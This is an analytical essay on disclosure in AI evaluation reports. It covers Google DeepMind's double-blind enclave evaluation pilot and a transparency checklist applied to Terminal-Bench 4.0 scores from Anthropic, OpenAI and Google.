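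McCaslin and colleagues recommend third-party attestation for hazardous material. The lab leaves the dangerous details out of its report, shows them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement. A useful statement would be specific: "We read all 33 questions and the model's answers, regraded ten of them, and found that the public summary is accurate. The developer paid us and could not edit this statement."

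The last sentence of that statement matters because readers can't check the rest. Yet reports often omit this kind of information. Staufer and colleagues rated 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid, and 0.35 for their access and resources. Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and the UK institute), and all seven scored 0 for integrity. These scores aren't evidence of bias, and a government institute's funding is publicly known. But readers of an attestation have to trust the evaluator instead of the evidence, so it should explain why they can.

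Trade secrets are the hardest reason for withholding information to judge from outside. OpenAI qualifies its whole list with the words "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". If a lab used this exception to leave out its harness, readers might not notice. California's law has a better rule, which lets developers remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the full version for five years. In the four-field form, a reporter can do something similar by entering "unknown" with the reason "withheld".

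A lab could apply the same rule to any benchmark by writing, "We used a private harness with web search and code execution. We are withholding its prompts because they are part of an unreleased product." This places little burden on the lab, and readers learn that they can't reproduce the score and why.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

To test a closed model with secret questions, outside evaluators must either send the questions through the company's API or ask for the model's weights and run the test themselves. If they use the API, the company's servers receive the questions as plain text, and only promises and contracts prevent the company from keeping them. If they ask for the weights, the company must risk its most valuable property.

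In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid both risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a small Gemini model in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unused safety prompts from MLCommons, an organization that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own prompts about harmful content.

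The method depends on a secure enclave, a protected environment on a chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Changing the software changes the fingerprint. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the grading code.
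2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special powers.
3. Both request the signed fingerprint and check that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the questions to practice with.
5. Each uploads its real material to the enclave in encrypted form.
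6. Each reviews the other's code. Either side may black out secret parts, but a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The pilot is an advance on earlier work. Anthropic and the UK institute had tried a similar method in 2024 using only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, which describes the software behind the pilot. They tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a five-row sample of a biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing confidential material.

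But the pilot did not fully carry out its sixth step. That would have required Google to rewrite Gemini's code using only functions from public libraries, which the team considered too large a job. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code that handled its questions. Google told AVERI about this limit, and AVERI accepted it.

The third step also had weaknesses. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the enclave's software from public code and get the same fingerprint, which proves what the software does. Parts of Google's software can't be rebuilt this way because the process uses private keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the report containing the fingerprint.

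The enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, so the party that the evaluators most needed to keep out ran the servers. They still had the protection of Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, and nothing suggests that Google tried to get around it. But Google's statement that it "cannot see" the questions depends on assumptions that outsiders can't completely check. Trask and colleagues, who include Google staff, list these problems as future work. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with an independent service to verify the fingerprint, would remove much of the difficulty.

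Evaluators must also trust that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. They could test this by sending a few questions to both the enclave and the public version of the model and comparing the answers, though this would sacrifice those questions.

An enclave keeps questions from leaking after a test, but it can't undo what a model learned beforehand. The MLCommons prompts had never been through any model, so direct contamination was very unlikely, but Gemini could still have been trained on similar ones. Comparing its results on these prompts with its results on published ones might have shown whether exposure made a difference. The pilot shows that the procedure can be run, but the technical report contains no scores, so we can't tell whether secrecy changed the results.

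Labs may not be able to use this method routinely for some time. The pilot ran a small model on a single NVIDIA H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computation, and Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck. Labs and evaluators could reduce that work by agreeing on standard contracts and reusing code that both sides have already approved.

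The contracts should also cover publication. In the seventh step, the two sides choose who receives the result, and the enclave doesn't force them to release it. A company could commission five double-blind tests and announce only the best score, unless it agrees before each run that the score will be public.

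## The checklist applied to three published scores

In the first three days of September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the 66-task test of command-line work, and OpenAI reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2%.

Three different testers produced these scores, so they are not a reliable ranking. The Gemini score came from Artificial Analysis and is weak evidence of how Google reports its own results. OpenAI's September model is a better match for Anthropic's than the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, because the two labs published those models' results two days apart.

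### The benchmark and its public leaderboard

Terminal-Bench 4.0 removes 8 of version 3.0's 74 tasks and repairs 19. It removes two because their solutions had become public, two because models refused them, two because all the latest models always solved them, and two because of unresolved faults. Each task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

These changes had a large effect. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench lists Claude Fable 5 at 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4%. On version 4.0, the public leaderboard had Fable 5 at 44.5% and Sol at 37.3%, so the order reversed. The removal of eight tasks can't fully explain Fable 5's rise. Even if it had failed all eight, removing them would have raised its score to only 37.9% on the remaining 66, without the repairs and longer limits.

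Both labs named the version, which matters more now that the maintainers update the benchmark continuously. Evaluators have to run the models again when the first number of the version changes, but only have to regrade the old runs when the second does. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks with updated graders, so a lab that kept its models' work could update its September score by regrading that work.

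Anthropic also ran two older models, and Anthropic compares the results with the public leaderboard:

| Model | Anthropic's test (15 runs per task) | Public leaderboard (5 runs per task) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% |

Anthropic reasonably attributes the differences to noise. If we treat every run as independent, the standard error of the 2.5-point difference for Fable 5 is about 3.2 points. The true standard error is probably smaller because both tests used the same tasks, but the difference would be unremarkable even if the error were half as large.

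The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 13.8 points in Anthropic's tests, but it beat Fable 5's leaderboard score by only 11.3. Anthropic's comparison is better because it used the same set-up for both models, but the leaderboard shows that the gain doesn't depend on an unusually low result for Fable 5. The leaderboard isn't fully independent of the labs, since Anthropic and OpenAI help fund its tests.

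### The filled-in checklist

The same four labels apply to all three labs. An item is "stated" if readers can use it without guessing, "partly stated" if something important is missing, and "not stated" if it is absent from the documents used here. "Not applicable" means the lab did not run the test.

Anthropic's entries come from the general notes on training and testing in its system card and from the card's section on this benchmark. OpenAI's come from its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, except for training data, which comes from its separate system card. Google's come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, which listed no card for Gemini 4 Carbon in late November. Google may have described the model's training elsewhere.

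| Item | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 (55.8%) and Mythos 5.1 (60.9%) | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (57.9%) | Google DeepMind: Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%, outside test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Partly stated: broad types of source and a June 2026 cutoff (page 11) | Partly stated: a short section in the system card (page 6), but no cutoff on the launch page | Not stated: no model card in the index |
| Contamination check | Not stated for this benchmark (page 171) | Not stated for this benchmark | Not stated: no model card in the index |
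| Exclusions | Stated: the number of runs matches all 66 tasks (page 171) | Not stated | Not applicable |
| System version | Stated: final version of the model, two levels of safeguards, Claude Code, maximum effort (pages 167 and 171) | Partly stated: the model's name, but no harness, safeguards or effort level | Not applicable |
| Tools and web access | Partly stated: Claude Code in "bare" mode, with no mention of web access (page 171) | Not stated | Not applicable |
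| Inference budget | Partly stated: effort and runs per task, but not the tokens, time or money used (page 171) | Partly stated: the best score at any effort (note below the results) | Not applicable |
| Failures and error bars | Partly stated: standard errors, but no count of refusals or unfinished runs (page 171) | Not stated | Not applicable |
| Source of the gain | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated: no model card in the index |
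| Contrary results | Partly stated: weaker results on other benchmarks (pages 167 and 169) | Partly stated: rivals' higher scores on other benchmarks (results tables) | Not applicable |

Anthropic ran each task 15 times with Fable 5.1 and 10 times with Mythos 5.1. It reports 990 runs for Fable and 660 for Mythos, which are the totals 66 tasks would require, so it doesn't seem to have left out any runs.

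OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, but one run of each of the 66 tasks can't produce 57.9%, since 38 passes would be 57.6% and 39 would be 59.1%. If OpenAI used all 66 tasks and ran each the same number of times, the smallest number that fits is five runs per task, with 191 passes out of 330. Readers shouldn't have to work this out, especially for a benchmark that OpenAI charted at the top of the page on launch day.

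OpenAI's mark for inference budget is generous, because OpenAI explains in a note how it chose the score but not which effort level produced it. If five effort levels were equally good and each score had 2 points of random error, picking the best would inflate the result by about 2.3 points on average, more than Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1. The real bias is probably smaller, since scores usually rise with effort. Anthropic avoided the problem on this benchmark by using maximum effort throughout.

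Neither lab reports how many tokens its model used. The Terminal-Bench maintainers put Opus 5's total at 6.5 billion. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* explains that the leaderboard's totals cover the full evaluation, so with five runs per task, Opus 5 used about 20 million tokens per run. A customer would want to know whether Fable 5.1 or Astra needs as many.

OpenAI's footnotes on other benchmarks are much better. For FrontierCode, OpenAI printed the full instruction it gave Astra about avoiding unnecessary changes. It also warned that a 300-turn limit had kept GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 5.5% on a new hacking test, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. A Terminal-Bench footnote of the same quality would have filled in several rows of the table.

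OpenAI also checked for contamination in its cybersecurity tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 flaws found between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The drop doesn't measure memorization, because the new flaws may be harder and some may be impossible to exploit in the required way. But Astra's lead over Sol on the recent flaws is better evidence of skill than its perfect score on the known ones. OpenAI reports no similar check for Terminal-Bench.

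Both labs published results that complicate their main claims. In Anthropic's summary table, Opus 5 beats Fable 5.1 on SWE-bench Multimodal, 59.4% to 54.7%. OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but in its own table Astra is slightly behind Fable 5 on FrontierCode and behind both Fable 5 and Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' coding index. That table has no Fable 5.1 score for the index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's page, gives Fable 5.1 a score of 70 and Astra 67. OpenAI may not have had the figure in time.

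Google's column has many "not applicable" entries because it would be unfair to blame Google for what an outside tester left out. But Artificial Analysis can't fill in the rows on training data, contamination and the source of the gain, because only Google has that information.

Google publishes more about some of its other models. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available on October 13, has a model card and a separate safety report. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on training and on elicitation in safety tests.

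The presentation of Argon's benchmark results seems less helpful. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit written by an AI model, Google compared Argon with rivals in an image with 19 rows, and Google itself ran Argon for ten of them. The audit counted 13 outright wins for Argon, while the news site Mashable counted 14 top scores among 18 results. A text table would be easier to search and check.

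### What a careful reader may write

For Anthropic's general-access model, a reader could write: "In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Claude Code at maximum effort, 13.8 points more than Fable 5." The gain is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The same reader could add that Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Writing that "Fable 5.1 is a third better at engineering than Fable 5" would go too far, even though 55.8 is about a third more than 42.0, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how much the new model was trained on similar tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower than Fable 5 on FrontierCode.

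The evidence for OpenAI's score supports the claim "OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, its best result at any effort level," but not the claim "GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Fable 5.1 at terminal work."

If OpenAI ran each task five times, the standard error of the 2.1-point lead is about 3.1 points, again treating runs as independent. Two equally good models would then differ by at least 2.1 points about half the time. If the standard error were half as large, they would still differ by that much about 18% of the time.

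Changing the harness could also shift a score by more than the lead. Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a difference of 5.2 points. Fable 5's scores in Claude Code and Terminus 2 differed by 2.7 points. Anthropic found that version 4.0 is less sensitive to the harness, so the effect may be smaller now, but readers still need to know which harness OpenAI used.

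OpenAI's figures for rival models come from more than one test. Its 55.8% for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's card, and its 44.5% for Fable 5 matches the leaderboard score that Anthropic cited. Its 52.6% for Opus 5 matches neither source. Vellum, a software company, reproduced the table with slightly different scores: 57.7% for Astra, and Anthropic's own figures of 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5. Vellum may have taken the numbers from elsewhere, or OpenAI may have revised its table after launch, in which case a dated note would have prevented the confusion.

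For the Gemini model, a reader could write, "Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at high effort." Attributing this score to Google would be wrong, and concluding that "Gemini 4 Carbon beats GPT-6 Astra by seven points" would go too far, because the two scores come from different testers.

Artificial Analysis' own results allow a fairer comparison with OpenAI's newer model. It measured GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, at 67.2%. All three scores are consistent with running each task three times, for 198 runs per model, of which Carbon passed 129, Astra 127 and Kimi 133. If Artificial Analysis ran the test this way, Carbon passed only two more runs than Astra.

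### Whether the safeguards were on

OpenAI does not say whether Astra ran with its production safeguards on Terminal-Bench, and knowing this would change the comparison with Anthropic more than any other missing item. OpenAI disclosed that it removed those safeguards for some cybersecurity tests, but for Terminal-Bench it said only that it ran its models in its research environment or through its API.

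If Astra had the safeguards that customers get, Fable 5.1 is the right comparison, and Astra leads by 2.1 points. If it didn't, Mythos 5.1 is a closer match, and Astra trails by 3.0 points. Chance could explain either gap, but the choice of comparison changes whether Astra ranks above or below the other model. OpenAI compared Astra with Fable 5.1 here, but used scores from Mythos on ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym and explained this in a footnote.

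Anthropic published scores for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two versions have identical weights, so the 5.1-point difference between their scores must come from the safeguards or from chance. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs the safeguards intervened in. That number could matter, because the Terminal-Bench maintainers report that most of the errors remaining in version 4.0 are refusals or runs that exceeded the limit on output tokens.

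The estimated share of runs that the safeguards blocked depends heavily on how those runs were scored. Suppose the safeguards explain the whole gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, and Mythos 5.1 would have passed the blocked runs at its usual rate. If each blocked run scored zero, the safeguards stopped about 8% of Fable 5.1's runs, or 83 of 990. But on some other benchmarks, Anthropic let a substitute model finish blocked tasks. If Opus 5 did that here and passed at its own average rate of 52.3%, producing the same gap would require it to take over about 59% of the runs.

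The second figure is implausibly high, and blocked tasks are unlikely to be typical. Still, under the first figure almost all of the score comes from Fable 5.1, while under the second much of it comes from another model. Anthropic could settle this by reporting how many runs were blocked and how it scored them.

### Exposure to the tasks

Training data is the other gap that could change how readers interpret these scores, and it affects all three labs. Each of the 66 tasks is worth 1.5 points. A model that always passed two tasks from memory, and would otherwise have failed them, would gain 3.0 points, which is more than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1.

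This is a realistic concern, since the maintainers had already removed two tasks with public solutions. They mark the benchmark's data with a canary string, so each lab could report whether it filtered for that string when training the model.

Anthropic's June 2026 cutoff is useful, but readers also need the date each task became public. All 66 tasks come from version 3.0, so the release date of version 4.0 is too late to use for them.

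Google could easily start by disclosing a training cutoff for Gemini 4 Carbon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the model card for an earlier model, gives an unusually informative one. It puts the knowledge cutoff at March 2026 but warns that in some areas the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. However, it refers readers to the previous model's card for its approach to safety evaluation.
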